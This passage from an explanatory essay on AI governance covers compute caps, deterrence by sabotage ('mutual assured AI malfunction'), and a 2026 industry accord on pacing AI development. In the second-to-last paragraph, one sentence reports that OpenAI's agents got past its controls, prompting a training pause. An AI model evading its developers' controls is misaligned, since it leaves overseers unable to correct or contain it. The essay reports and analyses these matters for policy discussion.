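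Governments could enforce such a cap by watching only the largest sites, and would have little reason to bother hobbyists or universities. But the cap works only if no system below 1e27 FLOP is an uncontrollable AGI, and better methods make that less likely every year. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, which gives some protection if the cap is too high. MIRI's researchers chose a far lower number because they don't think anyone can know where the danger begins.

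In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state which sees a rival trying to build superintelligence will sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing the data centres, and that if every state expects this, none will try to build it. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* examines a similar arrangement, which it calls Threat of Sabotage, and treats its stability as an open research question.

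Deterrence depends on large data centres even more than a treaty does. A state has to be able to see a rival's project, judge how close it is to success, and attack it. Nobody could deter a small team with ordinary computers in this way, and a state that misjudged a rival's progress might start a war over a system that wasn't dangerous. MIRI's proposal is closer to deterrence than it looks, though, because Scher and colleagues want chips in a few known places partly so that other countries could disable them more easily if a government broke the rules.

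### The laboratories ask for a slower pace

In September 2026, some heads of the leading laboratories called for restraint themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for outside evaluators in the laboratories, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

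At the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the other five train most of the leading American models. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that a halt needed everyone's consent and that nobody could list everyone involved. Today, a list of these six companies plus DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and a few other Chinese developers would cover nearly everyone who could train a frontier model.

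But the accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't limit compute. No Chinese company signed it. The companies also have trouble pausing alone. In February, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI did pause the training of its latest models in September, after its agents got past its controls, but it planned to resume once it had better safeguards.

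Amodei's first step is the easiest because a company can take it alone. The second requires rivals to trust one another's claims about secret training runs, and they would need governments to check those claims and bring in the Chinese developers. Trump said in the same month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".
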